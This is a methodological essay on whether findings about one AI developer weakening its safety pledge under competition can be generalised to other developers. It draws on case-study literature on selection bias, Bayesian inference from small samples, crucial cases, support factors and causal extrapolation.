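Sceptics about small samples think that explaining why Anthropic revised its pledge reveals very little about other developers. The best-known statement of their position is *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), in which the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba held case studies to the same standards as statistical research. In their view, a researcher who wants to show that a cause produces an outcome has to compare cases that differ in the cause, and select them in a way that lets the outcome vary. A single case doesn't allow this comparison, and neither do several cases chosen because they ended the same way.

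King, Keohane and Verba thought that a study needed more than five observations even in the simplest circumstances, though probably fewer than twenty. Only about five companies are at the frontier of AI. King and his colleagues suggested getting more observations out of each case, for example by studying every release decision a company has made instead of one. Studying twenty of OpenAI's decisions would explain OpenAI's behaviour better, but it would still cover only one company.

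### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists call the error of choosing cases with the same outcome "selecting on the dependent variable", the dependent variable being the outcome a study tries to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how this error can make an unfounded conclusion look convincing. Scholars explaining why some developing countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers while growth was fastest, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour contributed to growth. They also had plausible mechanisms, such as a quiet workforce attracting foreign investors. But they hadn't checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour just as much.

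To make that check, Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and frequent legal strikes) to 4 (illegal or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. The table shows r², the share of the variation in growth that differences in repression statistically account for.

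| Countries compared | r² |
|---|---|
| East Asia | 0.56 |
| The developing world | 0.07 |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 0.01 |

The pattern that specialists on East Asia saw held within their region but not in the wider set, where growth was slightly lower in countries with more repression. East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year and African countries by 1.0 per cent, so choosing East Asian countries came close to choosing fast-growing ones. The last row is a reply to the defence that the theory was only about countries that had already industrialised to some extent. Geddes argued that five fast-growing countries could never have established the theory. She did not claim to have refuted it, because other differences between countries could hide a real effect.

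Researchers studying AI developers can easily make the same mistake. Frimpong, for example, looked for companies with a documented controversy or internal dispute. Someone who wants to know why developers weaken their pledges will naturally start with those that did and find that they all face competition, although developers that kept their pledges also have competitors.

A better test starts from the suspected cause. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, from the revolutions in France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with a certain social structure. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with roughly that structure and found eight cases in which a country had lost a war and been invaded or lost territory. Only one of these defeats, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions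 without a recent defeat. Her measure of threat was crude, as she admitted, but unlike the three successful revolutions, her eight cases could have counted against Skocpol's theory, because she chose them without regard to whether a revolution followed.

For AI, a researcher could start with the twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sort them by how close their rivals are, and count how many in each group have weakened their policies. The list was complete before most of these changes, so nobody could have chosen the companies to fit the result. However, eight of the twenty had no full safety framework to weaken in December 2025, and the count would cover only what companies publish.

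Selecting cases by their outcome can make a cause look weaker as well as stronger. King, Keohane and Verba imagine a business student who wants to know whether accounting courses raise starting salaries. Each course adds about $10,000, but the student looks only at graduates earning at least $100,000 and estimates $5,000. Graduates who took few courses are in his sample only if something else raised their pay, so the courses seem less important. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, give a similar example in which the estimated effect falls from 0.77 to 0.18. Similarly, a researcher who compared only companies that had greatly weakened their pledges would probably underestimate the effect of competition. Researchers overestimate a cause when they credit whatever their cases have in common without making a comparison, or when they happen to choose cases in which the cause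 has an unusually strong effect.

Collier and Mahoney also warn that critics of a study often disagree with its author about which cases it should be compared with. Close study of two companies leaves only three unexamined if the claim is about the five frontier developers, but the same two are a tiny and unusual sample of everyone who trains large models.

Studying more cases would solve only part of the problem. Hertog (2021), in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*, points out that the same cause can have different effects in different cases, so a researcher can correctly identify a mechanism in one case and wrongly attribute it to the rest. For example, schooling may raise economic growth on average but do little in a country whose labour market has no room for qualified workers. A precise estimate of the average can therefore give bad predictions for individual countries. Similarly,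 even a reliable finding that companies with close rivals usually weaken their pledges would leave some doubt about any one company.

### What three out of three would support

Suppose that researchers have studied three developers from the inside and found that close rivals led each one to weaken its safety commitments. How likely is the same mechanism to operate at a fourth developer?

The answer depends partly on what the researchers believed beforehand. Let θ be the proportion of developers that have the mechanism. A uniform prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any evidence comes in. If the proportion is θ, the probability of finding the mechanism in three developers out of three is θ³, so after the three studies each value of θ has a weight proportional to θ³. The probability that the next developer has the mechanism is the average of θ under these weights:

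∫θ⁴dθ ÷ ∫θ³dθ = (1/5) ÷ (1/4) = 4/5

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The general formula is Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s of the n developers studied have the mechanism.

The 80 per cent probability from three cases, which may seem generous to people who distrust small samples, applies to only one further developer. If there are twenty developers in all, the probability that all seventeen others have the mechanism is 4/21, or about 19 per cent. So three out of three would support a bet that the next company has the mechanism, but not the claim that "all of the labs" behave this way.

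The estimate also depends on the prior. A uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen one developer with the mechanism and one without. A prior equivalent to having seen one with it and three without would give 4/7, or 57 per cent, from the same three studies. With hundreds of cases, this difference would hardly matter.

The calculation also assumes that observed and unobserved developers are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of findings would stay the same if the companies in it traded places. In particular, learning that a company was studied must not change the probability that the mechanism operates there. Balls in a well-shaken urn meet this condition. But if the red balls are lighter and have risen to the top, someone who takes three from the top will overestimate the share of red balls underneath.

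Choosing AI companies at random would make the studied and unstudied ones exchangeable, but in practice researchers study the companies they can find out about. King, Keohane and Verba didn't recommend random selection for very small samples, and preferred choosing cases based on the suspected cause.

### How visibility distorts the count

Imagine that 10 of the 20 developers have the mechanism. Those that have it become visible to outsiders with a probability of 0.6, perhaps because weakening a commitment causes quarrels that reach the press. Those without it become visible with a probability of 0.1. On average, the groups would look like this:

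| Developers | With the mechanism | Without it | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Visible | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Hidden | 4 | 9 | 31% |

A researcher who picked three of the seven visible companies at random would find the mechanism in all three 57 per cent of the time. With three picked at random from all twenty companies, that would happen only about 11 per cent of the time. If all three visible picks have the mechanism, Laplace's rule gives an 80 per cent probability that the next company has it too, but the true probability for a hidden company is 31 per cent.

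A researcher can better estimate how many hidden companies have the mechanism by treating a company's obscurity as evidence. A company with the mechanism stays hidden with a probability of 0.4 and a company without it with a probability of 0.9, a likelihood ratio of about 0.44. Starting from even odds, that gives the 31 per cent in the table. This correction requires knowing roughly how visibility depends on the mechanism, which a researcher can't learn from the visible companies alone. Studying more of the visible companies does not help, because a researcher who examined all seven would find that six have the mechanism and become more confident of a figure that is wrong for the other thirteen.

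The distortion can also make the mechanism look rarer than it is. If companies that weaken their commitments become secretive, so that the two probabilities are swapped, only 14 per cent of visible developers have the mechanism but 69 per cent of hidden ones do. If both kinds of company are equally likely to become visible, there is no distortion, even when few are visible. A sceptic can therefore claim that counting visible developers doesn't settle whether hidden ones are different, but not that they must be.

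King, Keohane and Verba give the example of some European scholars who underestimated early African sculpture because much of it was wooden and had decayed, while stone sculpture from elsewhere survived. Decay had skewed the evidence, even though the scholars hadn't picked cases to suit their opinion. How serious this problem is for inferences about AI developers depends on how a company's decisions become known.

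### How AI developers come into view

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

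Those choices are not random. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more open than the nine that sell wholly or partly to consumers, earning around five times as many points on average on the indicators about what goes into building a model. Business customers may ask for such information before they buy. They may also punish a supplier more severely than consumers would for an unsafe product, in which case the most open companies would gain more from caution than the others do. Even a perfect score would reveal little about motives, because the indicators cover matters such as the wages paid for labelling data, not why an executive approved a release.

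Leaks reveal more about how a company makes decisions, but they happen only when someone is unhappy enough to leak. That person may be unhappy because the company's leaders are unusually careless or because its staff are unusually committed to safety. A developer whose employees never expected caution might take the same shortcuts without anyone leaking it.

Researchers can ask for information instead of waiting for it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied regulatory capture, in which an industry influences regulation so that it serves private interests over public ones. They used interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, research, think tanks and other parts of civil society, most of them in the United States. They found the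 experts through lists, web searches and referrals, and contacted nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which issues policymakers consider, as a channel of industry influence, and in 13 they named advocacy. These figures do not show what share of developers use either channel, because all the experts could have had the same two or three developers in mind. The researchers also showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some of the answers.

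Wei and colleagues defend their sample size partly by citing studies that reached saturation, the point at which new interviews add little, with similar or smaller samples. Saturation is a good reason to think that researchers have heard most of the ideas circulating among experts, but it doesn't show how common a practice is among developers. One interviewee warned that it is easy to treat the industry as monolithic, although companies enter policy debates with different motives. Leaving out company staff kept some self-serving answers out of the study, but it also meant that every account of the developers' motives came from outside the companies.

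#### The evidence from *Musk v. OpenAI*

A court can obtain documents that no interviewer would see. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and later started a rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity" by adding a for-profit arm to a non-profit. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included Brockman's diaries and hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and internal meeting notes. It showed that OpenAI's founders wanted to overtake Google, then the presumed leader in AI, and that they considered many ways of paying for computing power, including a cryptocurrency. Former board members also testified about their decision to dismiss Altman in 2023, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit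 against OpenAI*.

This is better evidence about incentives than a press release. Brockman probably did not write his diaries for a jury, and a record of the options OpenAI rejected can show what its leaders thought they would gain from the one they chose. However, both sides selected documents to support their case, and a researcher has to allow for that.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit adds almost no evidence about whether OpenAI stayed true to its mission. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that on 18 May an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the non-profit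 mission. The outcome therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI kept to its mission, or that it betrayed the mission and escaped on a technicality.

The lawsuit also arose from an unusual combination of a charitable mission that someone could accuse OpenAI of abandoning and a very rich co-founder who had fallen out with the others. A developer founded as an ordinary business, whose founders are still on good terms, might respond to the same commercial pressure and never have to disclose its emails. Lawsuits opened tobacco companies' archives too, but those also required someone with a claim worth bringing.

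#### What the law requires

Legal duties give a more useful selection of companies. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

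Disclosure laws in California and Europe cover a company because of its size or product, whether or not it has angry employees or a litigious founder. King, Keohane and Verba argue that choosing cases by a factor other than the outcome causes no bias as long as the analysis takes that factor into account. A researcher using the Californian disclosures knows the thresholds and can say that the findings may not hold for smaller companies. With leaks, nobody knows what determined which companies were exposed. But the laws mostly produce policies and incident reports. They don't require a company to publish the arguments its board heard before a release, and they don't cover a state project that sells nothing in California or Europe.

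### Whether being watched changes behaviour

Developers that start out alike can diverge once people are watching some of them. The transparency index was partly meant to cause such a change. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, as hoping that the comparison would motivate companies to improve. In the first edition, in October 2023, the average score was 37 and the best was 54. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* applied the same 100 indicators to 14 developers six months later, and the average had risen to 58.

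The higher scores in 2024 don't necessarily show that scrutiny was making developers more open, because the method had also changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, so some companies may have answered questions that nobody had asked them before. In 2025 the average fell to 40. That edition used new indicators and covered 13 companies, four of them for the first time, so its average is not strictly comparable with the 2024 one. But the new entrants can't account for the falls at companies that had been scored before, such as Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral, which dropped from 55 to 18. Stricter indicators may explain some of that, but the figures give little reason to think that being scored has a lasting effect.

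Geddes gives an example of how much a study's end date can matter. The economist Albert Hirschman's essay on inflation in Chile stops in 1961, when a conservative government had brought the rate down to 10 per cent. Hirschman expected the groups whose demands drove up prices to learn that their struggle was futile, but inflation later rose again. Geddes thinks that the government's stabilisation policies best explain the two years of low inflation at the end of the series, and that Hirschman relied too heavily on those years.

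Scrutiny may change what developers disclose without changing what they do. Executives who have watched a rival's diaries read out in court may write fewer candid notes, and later researchers would find less evidence of commercial motives even if those motives had not weakened. But a company that publishes a detailed policy gives its staff and critics something to hold it to, and may behave more cautiously as a result. Caution at a closely watched company is therefore weak evidence of caution at a hidden one. Carelessness at a watched company is stronger evidence that hidden companies are careless too, because they have less to lose by it.

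### If even the most careful developer gives way

The best-known reply to the sceptics builds on this asymmetry. In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that a single well-chosen case can test a theory. Success in a least-likely case, where one would expect the theory to fail, is strong support for it, and failure in a most-likely case, where one would expect it to succeed, is especially damaging. Eckstein's examples included Robert Michels, who wanted to show that every large organisation comes under the control of a few leaders. Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions, whose members believed in democracy more than almost anyone. If a small elite ran even those, he could argue, elites ran other organisations too.

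Applied to AI, the argument is that Anthropic was the developer most committed to safety, that competition led even Anthropic to weaken its pledge, and that other developers will therefore do the same. The argument relies on Anthropic differing from the others in a known direction, so it doesn't need exchangeability, and the sceptic's point that Anthropic is unrepresentative supports it.

The conclusion follows only if the other developers are under at least as much pressure as Anthropic and are less able or willing to resist it. The second assumption is plausible for several of them. The first is much weaker, because a large part of the pressure on Anthropic came from its own pledge to pause if it could not meet requirements that it later found nearly impossible to meet. A developer that made no such pledge would not face that part of the pressure.

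Suppose a developer drops a pledge when the difficulty of keeping it exceeds the developer's attachment to it, with both measured from 0 to 10. A developer with an attachment of 8 drops a pledge with a difficulty of 9, while one with an attachment of 3 keeps a pledge with a difficulty of 1. The less committed developer has the better record because it promised almost nothing. By this reasoning, Anthropic may have been a most-likely case for breaking a promise, even though it was a least-likely case for carelessness.

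A defender of the argument can choose an outcome that could occur at any company, such as releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards because a rival is close. Anthropic would be a good least-likely case for that outcome, but its revised policy isn't an instance of it, because the revision changes only what the company promises to do. Anthropic maintains that it has not yet faced a choice between pausing and letting careless rivals get ahead. If it did release such a model, the argument would become far stronger.

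How strong the revision is as evidence depends on what the observer expected of Anthropic. Suppose that if competition generally weakens developers' pledges, the probability of Anthropic weakening its own was 0.7. An observer who thought Anthropic very steadfast might put that probability at only 0.1 if competition has no such general effect. The likelihood ratio is then 7, which turns even odds into a probability of 88 per cent. An observer who thought the old pledge impractical might say 0.5 instead of 0.1, which gives a ratio of 1.4 and a probability of 58 per cent. Calling Anthropic a least-likely case assumes that the first observer is right. Hertog describes the older literature's grounds for such labels as "relatively hazy", because they rest on judgements about individual cases.

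King, Keohane and Verba rejected Eckstein's idea of a crucial case when the case supplies only one observation, because more than one cause may have been at work, the researcher may have measured something wrongly, and chance can affect any single result. All three problems arise here. Anthropic had hired a senior critic of its policy, which few of its rivals are likely to have done. "Most committed to safety" is an outsider's impression, based largely on the public promises whose strength is in question. If someone else had led the rewriting, the pause might have survived for another year.

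The three authors did accept that a single observation is useful when it can be compared with others. The most informative comparison would be a developer with an equally demanding pledge but no close rivals, or one with close rivals that kept such a pledge even though it lost a lot by doing so. Without either, the least-likely argument supports a fairly narrow forecast: a developer that has promised as much as Anthropic did, has rivals at least as close and cares less about keeping its word will probably weaken its promise too. Applying that forecast to a particular company requires first finding out whether it meets those conditions.

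## The view that a mechanism can be extended where its conditions are present

People who trust mechanisms look for the conditions under which competition loosened a pledge at one company and check whether another company meets them, rather than counting cases. A study of Anthropic could then support a claim about a developer that differs from Anthropic in most respects, if both companies meet those conditions. By the same reasoning, studies of twenty developers would be little help in understanding another that lacked one of the conditions.

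### What carries over from one case

In *Mechanism-based theorizing and generalization from case studies*, the sociologist Ylikoski distinguishes two things that researchers call mechanisms. A causal scenario is an account of how one particular outcome came about. A mechanism scheme is an abstract pattern, such as the self-fulfilling prophecy, that researchers can adapt to explain very different cases. The story of Anthropic's revision, including Karnofsky's year of arguing for it, is a causal scenario that no other developer will repeat. "A developer drops a promise when keeping it would benefit a rival" is a mechanism scheme that other developers might fit.

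Ylikoski's main example is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They spent over ten years and conducted more than 200 interviews to find out how the *U.S. News* rankings had changed the schools. At first, most deans thought the rankings were incompetent and harmful. But applicants had a couple of hundred schools to choose from and little idea how to compare them, so they used the rankings. Employers began to use them too, or people believed they did. Students and alumni then pressed the deans to improve their school's rank, and schools changed whom they admitted and how they spent their money.

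Legal education was an extreme case, because one ranking dominated it. Ylikoski therefore doesn't expect other rankings to have the same results, but he does expect three elements of the story to matter elsewhere:

- Commensuration: people facing a hard choice trust the ranking to reduce many differences to one scale.
- Narrative: outsiders demand that the head of the organisation explain its position and plan to improve it.
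- Reverse engineering: the head can work out how to raise the organisation's position.

If any of these elements is missing, Ylikoski expects the ranking to have no such effect, unless another mechanism takes its place. He also predicts that several prominent rankings based on different principles would change schools much less than a single one, because each would influence fewer people and be harder to game. Espeland and Sauder never observed that situation in law schools, so the prediction could not have come from counting their cases.

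The checklist also suggests why scoring AI developers on transparency may have had little lasting effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes its indicators, so a company can see how to raise its score. But if customers don't choose models by the score, nobody will press the chief executive to explain a low one.

Ylikoski is cautious about prediction. The same mechanism can have different results in different surroundings, so finding it at a second organisation doesn't guarantee the same outcome. A mechanism scheme gives an analyst a good idea of what to look for at an unobserved developer, but forecasting what the developer will do takes more information.

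### Four routes to a general claim

The political scientist Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, describes four ways of getting from a case to a contingent generalisation, a claim about the cases that share certain features.

One approach is to study a typical case. A researcher with a statistical model can pick a case that the model predicts well, then check whether the expected mechanism operated there. Bennett warns that such a case may look typical only because two rare influences pushed it in opposite directions and cancelled out. With only five frontier developers, it is hard to say what a typical one would be.

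Another approach is to study a most-likely or least-likely case. Bennett adds that a theory's success in a least-likely case is most impressive when the rival explanations all predict the opposite outcome. This weakens the popular argument from Anthropic's case, because unworkable thresholds and the absence of regulation would also have led the company to loosen its pledge.

Bennett's third route relies on the mechanism, and he illustrates it with two extremes. Suppose a voter whose party and ideology favour candidate A votes for candidate B, and explains that B is her sister-in-law. The explanation is convincing, but it applies to hardly anyone else, because few voters in a large electorate are related to a candidate. At the other extreme, Darwin studied a few species of bird and arrived at a theory that should apply to all living things, because the processes it requires occur in all of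 them. The researcher has to know both how the mechanism works and how common the conditions it needs are.

Anthropic's case is somewhere between the two. Close rivals are probably common among frontier developers and demanding promises to pause less common, while senior critics like Karnofsky may be rare. The mechanism would extend to many developers if it required only close rivals, but it would be closer to the sister-in-law's case if it also required such a critic.

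A medical example shows how much doctors can learn from one case. In CAR-T therapy, doctors alter a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Among the first patients with ordinarily fatal cancers, three recovered completely, five improved at least temporarily, and two showed no effect. In 2012 a young leukaemia patient, Emily Whitehead, nearly died within days of treatment. Her doctors found that one inflammatory protein was at 1,000 times its normal level and gave her a drug that blocks it, and she recovered. Ten or eleven patients are too few for strong statistical conclusions, but her case showed that the altered cells were destroying the cancer and how doctors might control a dangerous side effect.

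Emily Whitehead's doctors could learn a great deal from her recovery because biologists already knew much about human immune systems and how alike they are. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the boards of AI companies. A well-documented decision at one developer may therefore be as striking as her recovery, yet leave more doubt about other developers than her recovery did about other patients.

The last of Bennett's routes, typological theorising, sorts cases by combinations of conditions. He illustrates it with the question of whether a government facing an epidemic isolates patients or quarantines whole areas. He classifies cases by whether the disease is airborne, whether the health system has high capacity, and whether people can easily escape a quarantine. This gives eight combinations, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the Ebola outbreak of 2013–2015 supply cases for six of them. Governments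 in every airborne combination used quarantine. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone shared a combination for which the theory made no clear prediction, and only Liberia attempted a quarantine.

A typology of AI developers based on three yes-or-no features would have eight rows, and the five frontier companies could fill at most five of them. An unobserved developer in a filled row has a studied counterpart only if someone has examined a company in that row. Any forecast about a developer in an empty row, such as a state project with a costly pledge and no investors, would rest on theory alone.

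### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright explains why a policy that works in one place may fail in another. A cause usually needs other conditions, called support factors, to produce its effect, just as a struck match needs oxygen to light. If a policy worked in one place, its support factors were present there, but people who want to use it elsewhere have to find out whether they have those factors too.

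An experiment in Kenya shows how easily researchers can overlook a condition that a mechanism depends on. Trials in India and Kenya had found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts improved children's learning, but non-governmental organisations had run the schemes. The economist Tessa Bold and her colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 192 Kenyan schools to a control group, a scheme run by such an organisation, or essentially the same scheme run by the Ministry of Education. Pupils did better than the control group when the organisation ran the scheme, but not when the ministry did. The scheme needed something that the organisation supplied and the ministry didn't. The earlier trials couldn't reveal this because they hadn't varied who ran the scheme.

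A real mechanism may apply to few organisations because the others lack the support factors it needs. Suppose competition always loosens a pledge when three support factors are present, and each is present at 70 per cent of unobserved developers, independently of the others. All three are then present at about 34 per cent of them (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). An analyst who correctly explained one case would be wrong to expect the same mechanism at most of these developers.

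Cartwright also stresses that where a causal claim holds depends on how abstractly it describes the cause. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children better. A similar project in Bangladesh had little effect. In many households there, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled how the family shared its food. The claim "teaching mothers improves nutrition" held in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh, while "teaching whoever controls a child's food improves nutrition" might hold in both.

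The principle that fear of losing investors loosens pledges can't apply to a government laboratory with no investors. A broader principle, that decision-makers loosen a pledge when keeping it would lose them support they depend on, might apply, but an analyst would first have to find out whose support the laboratory's directors depend on and what those people want. The analyst has to identify the supporter before seeing what the laboratory does, because if an analyst can always name some supporter afterward, the principle will fit any decision and predict nothing.

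Researchers can help others extend a mechanism to new cases by recording the conditions of the case they study. *Drawing Lessons from Case Studies by Enhancing Comparability* (2012) argues that a study's value for other settings depends less on whether its case is typical than on whether readers can compare it with their own cases. A study of Anthropic would be easier to extend if it recorded who could approve a weaker policy and what the company would have lost by delaying, even if Anthropic is unlike every other developer.

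### The extrapolator's circle

Checking whether a developer has the right support factors requires knowing something about the developer. This leads to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the extrapolator's circle. People extend findings from a studied case to another setting, the target, because they can't study the target well enough directly. To justify this, they need to know that the target resembles the studied case in the relevant respects. But if they know enough to establish that, they may already know the answer and not need the studied case.

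*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) illustrates the problem with a simple causal chain. Suppose that in population A, X causes Y through an intermediate step Z, and a researcher wants to know whether X also causes Y in population B. The researcher tries to justify the extension by showing that B has the same mechanism, which requires showing that X leads to Z and Z leads to Y in B. But this already establishes that X causes Y in B, so the work on A is redundant.

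One way to avoid the circle is to assume that the two settings are alike until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out that this makes extension seem most justified where people know least, because they will have found the fewest differences. Applied to AI, simple induction would make claims about what "all of the labs" do seem most justified for the most secretive developer.

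Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. The researcher first traces the mechanism in the setting that can be studied, then compares that setting with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that would change the outcome. Stages close to the outcome are especially useful if every effect of the cause has to pass through them, because any earlier difference that affects the outcome will also show up there.

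His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found that it does so in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Testing aflatoxin on people would have been unethical, so researchers wanted to know whether humans were more like rats or mice. All three species process the poison similarly at first, but mice then detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans don't. Researchers also found that the processed poison binds to DNA in rat liver cells, and that a characteristic mutation occurs in both rats and laboratory-grown human cells.

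The rat was therefore the better guide, and nobody had to trace the whole process in a living person. The poison left more of these DNA complexes in human cells than in rats, so the effect in humans might be at least as large as the effect in rats. Trott is cautious about this last inference because the human cells were in a laboratory and the rat cells were in living animals.

For pledges, an analyst would start with the steps at Anthropic that led from close rivals to the board's approval of a weaker pledge. How close a developer's rivals are is fairly easy to judge from outside, because companies release their models. Drafting probably differs between developers in many ways that don't affect the outcome. Approval is the stage to compare, because every official change to a pledge requires it. An analyst would ask who can approve a weaker pledge at the unobserved developer, and how those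 people have acted when caution hurt the company. If they once held back a smaller product after a failed test while a competitor launched its own, that would be useful evidence, though it wouldn't settle what they would do about the pledge.

Khosrowi doubts that comparative process tracing can help as much with forecasts. He distinguishes attributive extrapolation, which means inferring whether a known cause produced an outcome that has already happened, from predictive extrapolation, which means inferring what a cause will do where it hasn't yet acted. The aflatoxin question was attributive, because people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer. Whether competition led some unstudied developer to weaken a pledge would also be an attributive question, and researchers could look for drafts or former employees who remember the decision.

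When a developer has not yet faced a close rival, its response has to be predicted, and the stages of the mechanism near the outcome have left no traces to compare. Khosrowi argues that the features that matter most, such as people's psychological dispositions, often become visible only when people respond to the change whose effect one wants to predict. He thinks the statistical data economists prefer won't overcome this difficulty, and suggests that they consider qualitative evidence, which for a developer might mean its charter and interviews with former staff. Steel's method is therefore better suited to explaining what an unobserved developer has done than to forecasting what it will do.

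### Adjusting a rate for a known difference

Sometimes an analyst knows how the target differs from the studied organisations and can put figures on the difference. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when people can calculate a causal effect in one population from results in another. In its simplest form, their formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over the values of z

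Here x is the cause, y is the outcome and z is a feature that changes how strongly x affects y. The expression do(x) means that something brings x about, which may have different results from cases where x merely occurs. P stands for probabilities among the organisations studied, and P\* for probabilities in the target group. The analyst takes the rate for each type of organisation from the studied group, then averages those rates, weighted by the mix of types in the target group.

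Suppose a rival's release leads 80 per cent of investor-dependent developers to loosen a pledge, but only 20 per cent of others. Suppose also that three quarters of the studied developers depend on investors, compared with one quarter of the unobserved ones.

| Group | Share that depends on investors | Calculation | Rate of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 75% | 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 | 65% |
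| Unobserved | 25% | 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 | 35% |

Applying the studied group's 65 per cent to the unobserved group would give an estimate nearly twice the true figure. The adjustment requires only the share of unobserved developers that depends on investors, not information about how any of them has responded to a rival, so it seems to avoid the extrapolator's circle.

The adjustment is valid only if developers with the same level of dependence on investors would respond to a rival's release at the same rate in both groups. Any other differences between the groups must either not affect the response or balance out among developers with the same level of dependence. The studied group must also include every level of dependence found in the target group, because there is no rate to use for a level that nobody has examined.

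Khosrowi describes three levels at which populations can differ, and the formula as used here corrects for only one, the mix of types. The strength of an effect can also differ. If investors in the unobserved group were more patient, so that only 50 per cent of the developers that depend on them loosened a pledge, the group's overall rate would be 27.5 per cent instead of 35. The mechanism can also have a different structure. Khosrowi imagines extra lessons that help pupils in one population but harm them in another, where classmates stigmatise anyone who needs help. Similarly, outside investors might push one developer to release faster, while investors who fear lawsuits might push another to wait.

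To verify that the mechanism has the same strength and structure among unobserved developers, an analyst would need to know how those developers respond, which is the extrapolator's circle again. Assuming this without verifying it would be what Khosrowi calls "extrapolation based on hope".

If investor-dependent developers are more likely to be studied when they loosen a pledge, the 80 per cent rate is too high for the unobserved ones, and adjusting for dependence on investors won't correct it. A few case studies can suggest that dependence on investors matters and should be adjusted for, but estimating the 80 and 20 per cent rates requires studying many more developers than anyone has.

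### When one outcome hides several mechanisms

A serious objection to extending a mechanism is mechanistic heterogeneity. Two developers may loosen a pledge for different reasons, which is an example of equifinality, and one cause may also trigger different mechanisms with different results.

Different mechanisms can produce the same outcome even within one study. Ylikoski notes that Espeland and Sauder found four ways in which a law school's ranking could become self-fulfilling. For example, a small measurement error could lower a school's rank and put off good applicants, or a university could use the ranking to set its law school's budget. In both cases a lower rank would weaken the school, but protecting its budget would help only in the second.

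Broad categories make the difficulty worse. "Competition" may refer to rivalry for customers, investors, staff or government contracts, and each can affect a pledge differently. A developer losing customers might shorten its tests, while one losing researchers to a rival might raise salaries and leave its safety policy alone. If an analyst records both as under competitive pressure, a mechanism found at the first will seem to apply to the second.

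Mechanisms can also hide each other's effects. A rival's release may make a developer's executives want to launch sooner while making its nervous customers ask for more testing. If the two pressures cancel out, the developer's testing pledge stays the same, and an observer may conclude that competition had no effect. The same release could lead another developer to loosen its pledge if its customers don't ask about testing.

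One reply is to trace the mechanism in one case, then in a very similar one, and then in cases that differ more and more. If the mechanism appears in a start-up that depends on investors, a division of a large technology company and a developer funded by its founder, it probably doesn't depend on how a developer is funded. Finding it in three similar start-ups would show much less. If the mechanism is missing from a case, the differences between that case and the last one where it appeared suggest which condition it needs. But the researcher can only choose among developers that are open to study, so hidden developers may share something that all the studied cases lack.

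The other reply is to state which cases the mechanism is meant to cover and check for it in each one. The political scientist Dale Copeland did this in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argued that great powers tend to keep the peace when their leaders expect trade to continue, and become more aggressive when they expect to lose it, regardless of how much they are trading at the time. He covered essentially all the significant crises and wars between great powers from 1790 to 1991, divided into 40 case periods. He examined the evidence on leaders' beliefs in each period and concluded that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of them.

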